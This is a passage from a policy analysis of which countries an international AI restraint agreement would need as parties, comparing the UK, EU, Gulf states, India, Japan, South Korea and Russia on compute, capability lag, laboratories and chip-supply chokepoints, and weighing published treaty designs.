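Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica without being a signatory. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains that the unofficial American and Taiwanese representative offices endorsed the declaration in a joint statement. This is a more recent precedent than the nuclear agreement for including Taiwan without recognising it, although China had no say in the arrangement.

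The members have promised little. The original declaration doesn't appear to be binding like a treaty. On 15 November 2026 ten of them signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The ten were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. They agreed on broad definitions of the technologies and infrastructure that need protection, and reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on them. They also resolved to set up working groups on subjects including supply chains and security, and five groups have been proposed so far.

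The text contains no common export controls or list of countries to refuse, and it does not limit what anyone may train. Its signatories want to protect "super intelligence" supply chains so that they can build more AI. For some of them, according to a footnote, the term simply means artificial intelligence. At the June meeting Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction".

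The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan are not among the San Francisco signatories, so the group that has gone furthest does not include the countries that make EUV machines and most advanced AI processors. If those three joined the working groups, a restraint agreement could use the groups to coordinate export controls. The agreement would also have to bring in China, which has good reason to see Pax Silica as an attempt to keep it behind.

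## Which criteria include the UK, the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan, Korea and Russia

The table shows how each candidate fares under a strict and a loose cut-off wherever a criterion needs one. "In" means the candidate passes both, "out" means it fails both, and "depends" means the answer changes with the cut-off or with a definition. The two lag cut-offs are 12 months, which fits a one-year pause in which outsiders keep their old pace, and 60 months, which fits a ten-year pause in which they slow to half that pace.

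| Candidate | Capability lag (12 or 60 months) | Compute stock (150,000 or 30,000 H100-equivalents) | Training compute (10²⁵ or 10²⁴ FLOP) | Frontier laboratory (host or owner) | Chokepoint (3 or 30 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Depends: led in November 2025 if Google DeepMind is British, otherwise no score | Depends: at least 5,400, perhaps over 100,000 | Depends: 5 × 10²⁵ if Google DeepMind is British, otherwise nothing above 10²⁴ | Depends: hosts Google DeepMind but does not own it | Out: controls no step |
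| EU | Depends: 17 to 20 months (France) | In: up to 850,000 for all members together | Probably in: 2.1 × 10²⁵ (France) | Depends: hosts and owns Mistral, if a laboratory that far behind counts | Depends: makes all EUV machines but no high-bandwidth memory |
| Gulf | Depends: no recent score; Falcon-180B is over 36 months behind | Depends: about 118,000 in the UAE once Stargate's first phase runs | Depends: 3.8 × 10²⁴ (UAE); 1.05 × 10²⁵ (Saudi Arabia, on weak evidence) | Depends: hosts data centres for OpenAI but does not own it | Out: controls no step |
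| India | Depends: more than 17 months | Depends: 38,000 chips of mixed speeds | Out: 7.4 × 10²³ | Out: Sarvam AI is too far behind | Out: assembles servers |
| Japan | Depends: probably longer than South Korea's | Depends: at least 6,100, perhaps over 100,000 | Depends: 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Out: SoftBank's 11% of OpenAI carries no control | Depends: has materials and equipment but no advanced processors yet |
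| South Korea | Depends: 6 to 17 months | Depends: at least 26,000 once the 2025 order is installed | Depends: 1.25 × 10²⁴ | Depends: hosts and owns Motif and Upstage, if they count | In: makes both memory and processors |
| Russia | Depends: roughly 12 to 24 months | Out: about 9,000 chips reported | Depends: 3 to 4.3 × 10²⁴ | Depends: hosts and owns Sber's laboratory, if it counts | Out: controls no step |

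The answer is "depends" in 24 of the 35 cells, so drafters could add or remove most of these candidates by changing a numerical threshold, without any new information about them. "Out" in the last column means only that a candidate controls no step today, since almost any industrial country might build a chip industry given thirty years.

### Britain, the EU, the Gulf, Japan and South Korea

If a laboratory is assigned to the state where its researchers work, Google DeepMind puts Britain among the leaders. If it is assigned to its owner's state, Britain has no frontier laboratory at any cut-off. Britain could also qualify through its chips, because the 120,000 that Nvidia is due to supply by the end of 2026 would take it past both chip cut-offs. Britain's researchers could start a new laboratory outside Alphabet, which is a reason to get Britain to accept the limits. But the limits should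 not depend on Britain's acceptance, because its parliament could then delay limits on laboratories that it does not control.

The chip count is enough to include the EU if its members are counted together. Only a cut-off above 850,000 chips, almost six times the strict one, would exclude it. Counted separately, few if any members are certain to have even 30,000. If the criterion is capability lag, France falls within a cut-off of 24 months but not one of 12. The EU's chips, lithography and market together make a fairly strong case for requiring its membership in a long agreement. Requiring it in a one-year pause would be an inclusion error, since France could not catch up in time.

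Whether the Gulf states qualify also depends on how many chips they have. Once the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are running, the Emirates will pass a threshold of 100,000 chips but not one of 150,000, which would take another 60 megawatts. The Emirates could shelter a foreign laboratory or seize its chips, but Washington could use its control over new chips to bring them into the agreement without letting them block it.

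The length of the agreement matters most for Japan, which probably fails the chokepoint test over three years but passes it over thirty. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan could become a necessary party to an agreement much shorter than thirty years. Japan and South Korea both narrowly pass the looser compute test. Raising its threshold from 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exclude them both, judging by their 2024 models.

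South Korea has the strongest case for inclusion of the seven. It passes the chokepoint test for both lengths of agreement, and its laboratories are closer to the frontier than any others outside the United States and China except Google DeepMind. Drafters who excluded it would have to accept that Korean factories could supply an outsider with 30,000 new H100-equivalents, the number used in that test. The best counter-argument is that Korean chip plants need foreign equipment, parts and photoresist, so the other members could pressure South Korea without making its ratification a condition.

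### India

Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, has trained the largest Indian model built from scratch. Its previous model was an adaptation of France's Mistral Small, and critics doubted that it counted as sovereign Indian technology, according to Business Standard's *Why Sarvam's new 105B model marks a shift*. The company trained Sarvam 105B entirely in India on 12 trillion tokens, as it explained in Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, and released it in early 2026. Only about 10.3 billion of its 105 billion parameters work on any one token, and the formula for training compute uses that smaller number:

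6 × 1.03 × 10¹⁰ × 1.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

India is therefore about a quarter short of the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold. *Sarvam likely to unveil India's maiden sovereign AI model by February* (Das, 2025) reported that the company expected to use more than 17 trillion tokens. With the same number of active parameters, that would have taken 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for India to qualify. Sarvam released an updated version on 22 November 2026. India already qualifies if Sarvam has used another 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP on the model since the original run, which fewer than 80 H100s could perform in 100 days.

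A shortage of chips did not keep the run small. The government subsidised Sarvam's access to 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. At the usual 40% efficiency, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, more than 30 times the compute used in the run. Sarvam would have used some of that capacity for experiments, other models and later training, but the Indian government could probably cross the 10²⁵ threshold by giving one developer a cluster of that size for a single run.

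Sarvam 105B scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index in April 2026, against 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 27 for Mistral Small 4 (Artificial Analysis, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). India's best model is behind one of France's small ones on this index, so India's lag is probably longer than France's 17 months. Sarvam's own results put the model slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. But on a hard test of command-line work, Artificial Analysis gave it 1.5%, against 20.5% for a Chinese model of about the same size.

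The November update averages 73.9 on eight benchmarks, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. That figure comes from a post on X, and nobody has audited it, according to The Free Press Journal's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Flash-Lite is one of Google's lightweight models, so matching it would still leave India well behind the frontier. This criterion excludes India from a one-year pause but would probably include it in a ten-year one.

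India is close to the looser cut-off of 30,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2025 an official said that the government had approved 38,000 GPUs of several types for its subsidised rental scheme. These would pass the cut-off if they were on average at least 80% as fast as an H100. Private companies have additional GPUs. Sarvam, for instance, has bought some without government support to run models for customers. Data centres that foreign companies plan to build in India would put it far above the cut-off. Google announced a gigawatt-scale campus at Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and a gigawatt can power almost 600,000 H100-equivalents.

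India depends on foreign suppliers for all these chips. Nvidia sells to India openly, and the licence rule that Washington introduced in November 2026 for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil did not name India. India's own part in the supply chain is small. The Indian company Netweb assembles servers around Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Nvidia, and Tata is building a plant for chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older. India belongs to Pax Silica, but other countries could easily replace what it supplies today.

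India's membership therefore depends on where the compute-stock threshold is set. At 30,000 India is a borderline member, while a threshold of 150,000 excludes it until one or two large foreign-owned data centres open there.

### Russia

Most Russian language models are adaptations of foreign ones. T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS built theirs on Alibaba's Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*. The main exception is GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, whose developers acknowledge that DeepSeek V3 inspired it. They appear to have copied the design but trained the model themselves. If they had started from DeepSeek's weights, only their own further training should count.

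GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for each token. Sources disagree about how much text Sber trained it on. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* gives 14 trillion tokens, which implies 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the cloud company immers.cloud gives more than 20 trillion, which implies at least 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Either figure puts Russia above a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and probably below one of 5 × 10²⁴. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, released in July 2026, is smaller, with 28 billion active parameters. Sber would have had to train it on about 60 trillion tokens to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

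Nobody has published an independent measurement of Russia's lag, but DeepSeek's models allow a rough estimate:

- GigaChat 3.1, from March 2026, performs about as well as DeepSeek V3 from December 2024, according to Xataka's *Rusia es la gran desaparecida de la carrera de la IA*. That is 15 months behind a Chinese model, and China's own average lag was about seven. Together they come to 22 months.
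- The table that Sber published with Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* gives the model an average of 60.1, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2 from December 2025. That is seven months behind a Chinese model, or about 14 in total. Sber chose the tests, though, and compared its model with a version of DeepSeek's that answers without long reasoning.

At face value, Sber covered a year of DeepSeek's progress in four months. But it could learn from DeepSeek's published models and methods, and a restraint agreement that bound China would end the supply of new ones. Russia might then progress much more slowly.

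Sber presented GigaChat 4 at a conference on 26 November 2026, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). Its licence lets anyone use and modify the model, and Sber ranks it among the world's best open-weight models, according to a press release that Business News This Week ran as *Sber unveils GigaChat 4, model capable of operating autonomously*. If the ranking is right, Russia may be less than 12 months behind and would have to join even a one-year pause. But there are good reasons to doubt it. In December 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th in Arena's Russian-language ranking, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. Vedomosti also reported that experts estimated the cost of developing GigaChat 4 at 4–6 billion roubles (about $50–80 million), whereas Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost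 $1.1 billion in 2026.

Russia does worst on chips. Nvidia and TSMC stopped supplying it after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An insider told RFE/RL (2025) that Sber had gathered about 9,000 GPUs since then, a figure nobody can verify. If they were all A100s, they would equal about 3,000 H100s. Yandex and the government have chips too, but the country would need at least three times Sber's reported total to reach the 30,000 cut-off.

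Russia's official plans would not take it there. The country aims to have one exaflop of computing capacity by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is the capacity of about 1,000 H100s in the number format common in AI training, or about 15,000 in the more precise format that supercomputer rankings use.

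Russian companies buy restricted chips through middlemen in third countries. Sber also wants Huawei's Ascend 950PR, but Chinese companies have already ordered large numbers of them, and according to Tom's Hardware the chip is better suited to running models than to training them. In January, Sber paid $356 million for 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, and the Russian designer Baikal promises AI chips in 2029 or 2030. None of this gives Russia anything other states need to make advanced chips.

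Electricity and security are also obstacles for Russia. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex and knocked out 11% of Russia's total capacity, with repairs expected to take up to six months, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*. The Moscow region was due to add only 66 megawatts in 2026, a third of the original plan. That much power could still run about 39,000 H100-equivalents, so Russia is limited more by its supply of chips than by electricity.

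The training-compute threshold is therefore the criterion most likely to include Russia, which qualifies at 10²⁴ FLOP but not at 10²⁵.

### Powers that the criteria do not count

Russia could do more damage to a restraint agreement by obstructing its enforcement than by training models. In March 2024 it used its Security Council veto to block the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Its nuclear weapons would also make other governments very reluctant to disable a data centre on its territory. Ukraine's drone strikes show that these weapons don't deter every attack, but Ukraine was already at war with Russia and had less to lose than a government at peace.

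Russia might also become a haven. At Sber's November conference, President Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev said that Russia had the world's cheapest electricity for data centres and could build them for both the United States and China, according to HeadTopics' *ズベルバンクがAIモデル「GigaChat」最新版発表 戦争の影響下で自国AI依存を推進*. A foreign laboratory that moved there would have electricity and a government able to resist outside pressure. It would have to find its own chips or use the few thousand that Sber already has, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three to ten days.

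The case for requiring Russia's membership is that the agreement would be hard to enforce against Russia or any state it chose to protect. The United States and China might also hesitate to accept decades of limits that did not bind Russia, the other large nuclear power.

The case that including Russia would be an error seems stronger. Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026) reports Bloomberg's judgement that Russia is unlikely to be able to build frontier models. Requiring Russia's ratification would also give it a veto over the agreement, and it would still have its Security Council veto and its nuclear weapons. Drafters can make the Security Council veto less important by relying on export controls and sanctions that members impose themselves.

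Russia has used such a position before. When Kyoto's share rule accidentally made Russia's ratification necessary, Russia took more than three years to ratify. Putin promised to speed up ratification in May 2004, on the day the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. He shows little sign of being an easier partner on AI. In November 2026 he warned against excessive bans on technology and against letting foreigners switch off Russian systems at the press of a button, according to TASS's *President Putin’s key statements at AI Journey conference*. He was talking about domestic policy, but a council led by the United States and China, with power over Russian data centres, would presumably worry him too.

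The criteria don't count two of India's strengths, its technical talent and its market. India has one of the world's largest pools of technical talent and a population of 1.45 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam rivals ChatGPT, Claude with AI models customised for India*. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Many of the researchers who come from other countries work in American laboratories. A halt would stop some of them from doing the work they wanted to do, and India could offer them jobs if it were outside the agreement. Spending by Indian customers could also support a foreign developer that had lost its American and Chinese customers. Sarvam's co-founder says that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them.

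These strengths matter more the longer the agreement lasts, because India would have more time to catch up, and it might do so if it kept its supply of chips. If India refused to join, it could also be easier for other developing countries to stay out.

However, India has long rejected treaties that divide states into those with a technology and those without. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for that reason, and also stayed out of the test-ban treaty. It has taken the same position on AI, arguing that governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. It did not sign the September Call, and it has stayed out of WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China is promoting. If the agreement required India's participation to take effect, it might never take effect.

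In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members export nuclear technology to India, although India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India placed its civilian reactors under IAEA inspection, but not its weapons programme. A restraint agreement could instead offer India chips for permitted uses in exchange for inspections. It could not exempt military sites as the nuclear deal did, because a single secret data centre would be enough to break the limits.

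A state's power to obstruct the agreement justifies making it a necessary party only if it could defeat the agreement from outside and would lose most of that power by joining. A haven would lose that power because it would have to open its data centres to inspectors, but a state with a Security Council veto would still have the veto after joining. If drafters treated either the veto or nuclear weapons as sufficient grounds, they would also have to make Britain and France necessary parties, and using nuclear weapons as the test would add Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

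### The EU as one party or 27

The EU can sign treaties in its own name. Its member governments authorise the negotiations, the European Commission usually conducts them, and the governments then conclude the treaty together, in most cases with the European Parliament's consent. On subjects where the EU has exclusive power, such as trade policy, it can join a treaty without its members. Where power is shared, the EU and its members usually all join, through a "mixed agreement".

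A restraint agreement would very likely be mixed, with both the EU and its member states as parties. The EU already regulates general-purpose models through the AI Act, so it could probably accept a limit on commercial training runs. But national security remains each member state's responsibility, so the EU would not control a French military laboratory. The EU also has common rules on exports of sensitive technology, including chip-making equipment, but the Dutch government decides whether ASML gets an export licence.

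The Kyoto Protocol shows how to share an obligation between the EU and its members. The EU and its then 15 members promised to cut their combined emissions by 8%, then divided the target among themselves. Germany had to cut its emissions by 21%, while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27%. If they missed the joint target, each country was responsible for its own share, together with the EU. The EU's ratification did not count in addition to those of its members, and the EU and its members could not both vote on the same question.

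A joint target suits emissions better than training runs. A large emissions cut in Germany can make up for an increase in Portugal, but restraint in Poland cannot offset a forbidden training run in France. Each member would therefore have to take on the full obligation for its own territory, while the EU handled market rules and common inspections. Nuclear inspections already work roughly this way. The EU states without nuclear weapons belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty individually, and the European Atomic Energy Community, which has its own inspectors, is a joint party to their inspection agreement with the IAEA.

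The choice of unit also affects whether the agreement ever takes effect. If each ratification has an independent 90% chance, the chance that all ratify in time is 5% for the EU and its 27 members, but 73% for France, Germany and the Netherlands alone. Drafters could name the EU as the necessary party and let its members ratify later, but the agreement wouldn't cover military activities until they did. Similarly, the EU and Canada have provisionally applied most of their 2016 trade agreement since 2017, without waiting for every national parliament.

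Counting the EU as one party also changes its result on the chokepoint test. The Netherlands has no advanced chip plant, but Intel makes processors with EUV machines in Ireland. Those machines are assembled in the Netherlands with German mirrors and lasers, so the EU has most of what it would need to make AI processors, though it would still lack high-bandwidth memory and the American light source. A united EU could therefore be a necessary party to a shorter agreement than the Netherlands alone would be.

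### Two states in the Gulf

The Gulf states have no equivalent of the EU to sign an agreement for them. The Gulf Cooperation Council, which links Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, negotiates trade agreements for its members. But its major decisions require unanimity, and it has no authority of its own over a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. Members can also withdraw from joint projects when they disagree, as the Emirates did in 2009 when it pulled out of a planned common currency after the others chose Riyadh for the central bank.

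The first phase of Stargate UAE supports about 118,000 H100-equivalents, and Humain's American licences cover almost 90,000 in Saudi Arabia. On those figures, neither state reaches 150,000 alone, but they would have about 208,000 together if the Gulf were treated as one candidate. The combined number means little unless the two governments would pool their chips, and so far they have set up competing national companies.

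The two states also have different relations with the governments that would run an agreement. The Emirates signed the September Call at its launch and the San Francisco Declaration in November, while Saudi Arabia signed neither. The Emirates also have more secure access to American chips, so they have more to lose by staying out of an agreement that the United States supports. Because Saudi Arabia's access is less secure, Washington can make a stronger immediate threat to cut it off, but Riyadh also has more reason to look for another supplier. Drafters should assess the two states separately, give each its own obligations, and prohibit moving chips from one to the other without notifying inspectors.

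## Combining the criteria and revising the list

No single criterion picks out every state that could matter to a restraint agreement. South Korea qualifies most clearly through its chip plants, Malaysia through its data centres and Britain through its researchers. Drafters could combine the criteria in at least four ways. They could require a state to join if it meets any criterion, or only if it meets all of them. They could add the results into a score, or use a different criterion for each kind of membership.

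### Any test, all tests or a score

In the comparison of seven candidates, 24 of the 35 results depended on a cut-off or a definition. All 24 count as fails under a strict reading and as passes under a loose one. The table assumes that the United States and China are members in every case.

| Rule | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Any test suffices | 4 members: the EU and South Korea join | 9 members: all seven join |
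| All tests required | 2 members: nobody joins | 4 members: the EU and South Korea join |

Requiring states to meet any one criterion, with strict cut-offs, gives the same four members as requiring them to meet all the criteria, with loose cut-offs. Choosing between "any" and "all" therefore settles little until the drafters also agree on the cut-offs, and experts disagree widely about numbers of this kind. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a hard limit on training runs, and those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

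The "any" list also grows when drafters test more countries. Taiwan passes the chokepoint test for both lengths of agreement, and Malaysia probably has more than 150,000 H100-equivalents, so the strict list would have six members instead of four. On the loose reading, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would have to ratify separately, so the agreement would need ten ratifications even if the EU acts as one party. If each member independently has a 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them ratify is 66% with four members and 35% with ten.

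Under the "all" rule, a state must pass every test, so the list can't include more states than pass the strictest one. If the training-compute cut-off rose to 10²⁶ FLOP, China would fail that test on the published record, leaving the United States as the only member.

Each rule also compounds a different kind of error. Suppose each of the five tests independently has a 10% chance of passing a harmless state. The "any" rule would then admit that state 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the time. If each test instead has a 10% chance of failing a dangerous state, the "all" rule leaves that state out 41% of the time. The real figures would be lower because the errors overlap. For example, a state whose chips analysts have undercounted has probably also trained larger models than they know about. Requiring any two passes is a compromise, but on the strict reading it keeps the EU and drops South Korea, the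 strongest of the seven candidates, which passes only the chokepoint test.

A score avoids some of these abrupt cutoffs. If a pass is worth one point, a "depends" half a point and a fail nothing, the EU gets 3.5 points out of 5, South Korea 3, Britain, the Gulf and Japan 2 each, Russia 1.5 and India 1. A pass mark of 2.5 admits two candidates, while a pass mark of 2 admits five.

A points system is also hard to weight. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, but if it passed only the chokepoint test, it would get one point, the same as India. The chokepoint test would have to be worth 2.5 points for Taiwan to reach the higher pass mark, and that would also bring in Japan. Adding points makes sense when strength on one test can make up for weakness on another, but a state needs only one good way to defeat an agreement.

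The International Monetary Fund uses a weighted formula as a guide to its members' voting power, with half the weight on the size of a country's economy. Governments still negotiate the final shares, and China's share is well below what the formula would give it.

### A different test for each role

The fourth method uses a separate list for each purpose. The limits could apply to every state whose chip count exceeds a low threshold, since a few hundred H100s are enough for a forbidden run. A stricter test could determine which states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, such as whether a state could build a frontier model, or supply the chips for one, before the agreement expires. Council seats could be assigned by ranking states on expertise or place in the supply chain.

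Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council may also invite selected parties to closed discussions, where they can argue their case and see sensitive information but cannot vote. Only Council members would fund the regular budget, so a state that wanted a vote would also have to pay a share. The non-voting role could suit a country such as Britain, which has expertise to offer but a weak claim to a veto.

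Separate roles make the treaty harder to negotiate. Governments care which tier they are in, as India did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a state with duties but no vote may refuse to join. The drafters would also have to defend several cut-offs instead of one.

### What published proposals imply

Four published designs choose their members very differently. Scher and colleagues start with a council of two. Finke, who studies how such agreements should end, assumes a large Western group plus China. Conjecture, a London AI company, wants middle powers to start without waiting for either superpower. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, proposes a club of American allies.

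| Proposal | Starting group | Criterion it implies | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China on the council; all other states invited to join as parties | Power to make the agreement pointless by refusing | Nobody, if the invitations succeed |
| Finke | NATO's 32 members and China | Capability lag, plus alliance with the leader | South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India, the Gulf |
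| Conjecture | Any states with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population between them | Market size | Possibly the United States and China |
| Forethought | United States, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Trust with secrets, plus chokepoints | China, Taiwan, France |

Scher and colleagues expect that the council may later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Russia could qualify for its power and the Netherlands for its leverage, but the paper doesn't say how to measure either, and it deliberately leaves membership to negotiation. Both founders, the United States and China, would have to agree to each new member, so China could keep Japan off the council indefinitely, and the United States could do the same to Russia.

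Finke assumes this group rather than recommending it. He thinks all states able to house frontier development would probably sign, and he chose a smaller group to check that his advice would still work if some did not. He describes the outsiders as having much less, but not negligible, ability to develop frontier AI. That may describe their models fairly, but it understates their chip manufacturing. Taiwan and South Korea, which together make most of the world's advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, would both be outside the group. So would Ireland, which is in the EU but not in NATO and where Intel makes processors with EUV machines.

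Conjecture's rule tests a group of states instead of each state separately. The EU and India could start the agreement on their own, with roughly 21% of world GDP (about 18% from the EU and 3.5% from India) and 23% of world population (about 5.5% from the EU and almost 18% from India). Its limits would then apply to laboratories including Mistral and Sarvam, but to none at the frontier. The United States and China would also pass as a pair. If India and China both stayed out, the coalition would need several large developing countries to meet the population requirement, however many rich countries had joined.

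This would be a serious exclusion error in choosing the members of a pause, but Conjecture's coalition is meant to put economic pressure on the superpowers. It would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders and respond to dangerous research with escalating sanctions, until the superpowers found it better to join. GDP is a reasonable measure of that kind of pressure. The plan depends on acting early, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept even complete economic isolation.

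"Middle power" has no settled definition, so a coalition of middle powers is hard to specify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence through its market, region or regulation. That definition could exclude Britain because Google DeepMind is based there, but Forethought puts Britain first in its list of examples.

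Forethought's project has the opposite aim to a restraint agreement. Its members would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. They would forbid frontier training elsewhere, but the project's own training runs might be three or ten times larger than any that companies would otherwise attempt. Four founders qualify because they already share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance, and the other four because they supply the chip industry. Taiwan also supplies the chip industry, but Forethought leaves it out of the founders to make it easier for China to join later. China is not a founder because Forethought presumes Washington would refuse to include it.

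The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States alone or any four other founders together could block them. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would still get cheap access to its AI and a share of its equity. A restraint agreement could divide roles in the same way, but it could not choose founders for their trust in one another, as a development project can, because it would be worth little without the rival its members trust least.

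### A share of the world's chips

Drafters can also set a condition for the members as a group, so that the agreement takes effect once enough states have ratified it. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications, three of them from Council members, according to *UK and US among first signatories of global AI treaty*. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova and San Marino were among the early signatories and could meet this requirement by themselves. The rule works for a convention on general standards but would be useless for a pause.

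An agreement can require its parties to pass two tests as a group before it takes effect. UNCITRAL's *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre* describes a draft rule that requires both a minimum number of ratifications and a minimum total of financial contributions. The AI equivalent would replace the financial test with a requirement that the parties together hold a given share of the world's chips.

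Suppose seven states hold 70, 15, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1% of all AI chips. The largest two hold 85%, the largest three 90%, the largest four 94% and the largest five 97%. A 90% rule therefore needs at least three members, and a 95% rule needs at least five.

Under the 90% rule, only the two largest states are indispensable. The third could stay out if the states with 4% and 3% joined, because the total would still reach 92%. Under the 95% rule, the third state could stay out only if all the others joined, which would bring the total to exactly 95%. Then even the state with 1% of the chips could block the agreement, much as Russia could under Kyoto once the United States had withdrawn.

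Even high coverage can leave a dangerous number of chips outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues make a similar point, arguing that inspectors must find old chips as well as track new ones because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, again an illustrative figure, a 95% rule leaves one million outside, over thirty times the 29,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

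The share an agreement needs follows from the number of chips its parties can tolerate outside:

required share = 1 − *U*/*T*,

where *U* is the tolerable number outside and *T* is the world total. With *T* at 20 million, keeping outsiders below 29,000 chips requires 99.86% coverage. Keeping them below the 290 that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP requires 99.9986%. The required share also rises as the industry grows. If the total reached 52 million after a year of growth at the recent rate, a 95% rule would leave 2.6 million outside.

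Nobody knows *T* precisely enough to apply such a rule, because estimates from sales can be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the parties had registered 19 million chips and believed the total was 20 million, they would think they had 95% coverage, but their actual coverage would be 63% if the total was 30 million.

A ceiling on the number of chips outside the agreement would match the danger better than a threshold based on share. Drafters could also apply the ceiling to each outside state separately, since a million chips in one country are more dangerous than the same number divided among twenty rivals. The count would still depend on estimates, because states outside the agreement have no duty to register their chips.

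### What each test rewards

Governments change their behaviour once they know what meeting a criterion brings. States near the threshold have a reason to build up their capabilities if meeting it brings a veto, but a reason to stay below it or hide their capabilities if it brings only inspections and limits.

| Criterion | How a state could gain a veto | How a state could escape duties |
|---|---|---|
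| Capability lag | Subsidise one developer and tune its model to the tests | Keep its best model away from testers |
| Compute stock | Buy 30,000 H100s, or attract a foreign company that will | Move chips across a border, or leave some undeclared |
| Training compute | Rent about 2,900 H100s for 100 days to pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Stop just below the line, or keep the run secret |
| Frontier laboratory | Buy control of one, or pay it to move | Let it register or move abroad |
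| Chokepoint | Spend years building a chip industry | Do very little, because customers know their suppliers |

At $31,000 each, 30,000 H100s would cost about $930 million before buildings and electricity. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost perhaps tens of millions of dollars, so meeting the training test would be the cheapest way for a state to gain a veto.

Some governments are already getting advice to expand their role in the AI supply chain, for reasons unrelated to any treaty. Forethought advises middle powers to host data centres for American laboratories in exchange for guaranteed access to their models, and to keep their leverage over the chip supply. It does not advise them to develop frontier models, because they would struggle to catch up. Chatham House suggests that a middle power with existing industrial strengths could become indispensable in one part of the supply chain.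 A state that followed this advice would do better on the compute-stock and chokepoint tests without getting any closer to the frontier.

The chokepoint test is the hardest to cheat, but it could still do harm, because a government gains a veto by mastering as many steps of chip-making as possible. If several governments did this, the industry would no longer be concentrated in a few places, and tracking chips from the factory would be much harder.

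An "any" rule is better for assigning duties, because a state can avoid them only by staying below the line on all five tests. Under an "all" rule, it could escape them by failing whichever test is easiest to fail, perhaps by keeping its best model private. An "all" rule is better for assigning vetoes, because a state must pass every test to get one, whereas under an "any" rule it could qualify by passing whichever test is easiest.

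A cut-off date in the past, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, would remove most of the reward for building up capacity in order to qualify. The drafters could count chips or training runs as of a day before the negotiations became public. They should use such a date only to decide which states get a veto, because a state that buys its chips later can still break the limits.

Offering benefits to members can reduce a state's incentive to hide its chips. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. It expects smaller states to hesitate at first because monitoring is most expensive while there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. A government just above the threshold might declare its chips willingly if membership gave it more computing than it could afford alone. The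 offer would do little to attract a state that wanted to build a frontier model.

### Keeping the list up to date

How a list should change depends on its purpose. The list of necessary parties matters only until the agreement takes effect, while the lists of bound parties and council members matter for as long as the agreement lasts. The test-ban treaty shows the danger of having no way to change the list of necessary parties before then. Its members can propose amendments only after it enters into force, so they cannot use that procedure to take a state off the list if it refuses to ratify.

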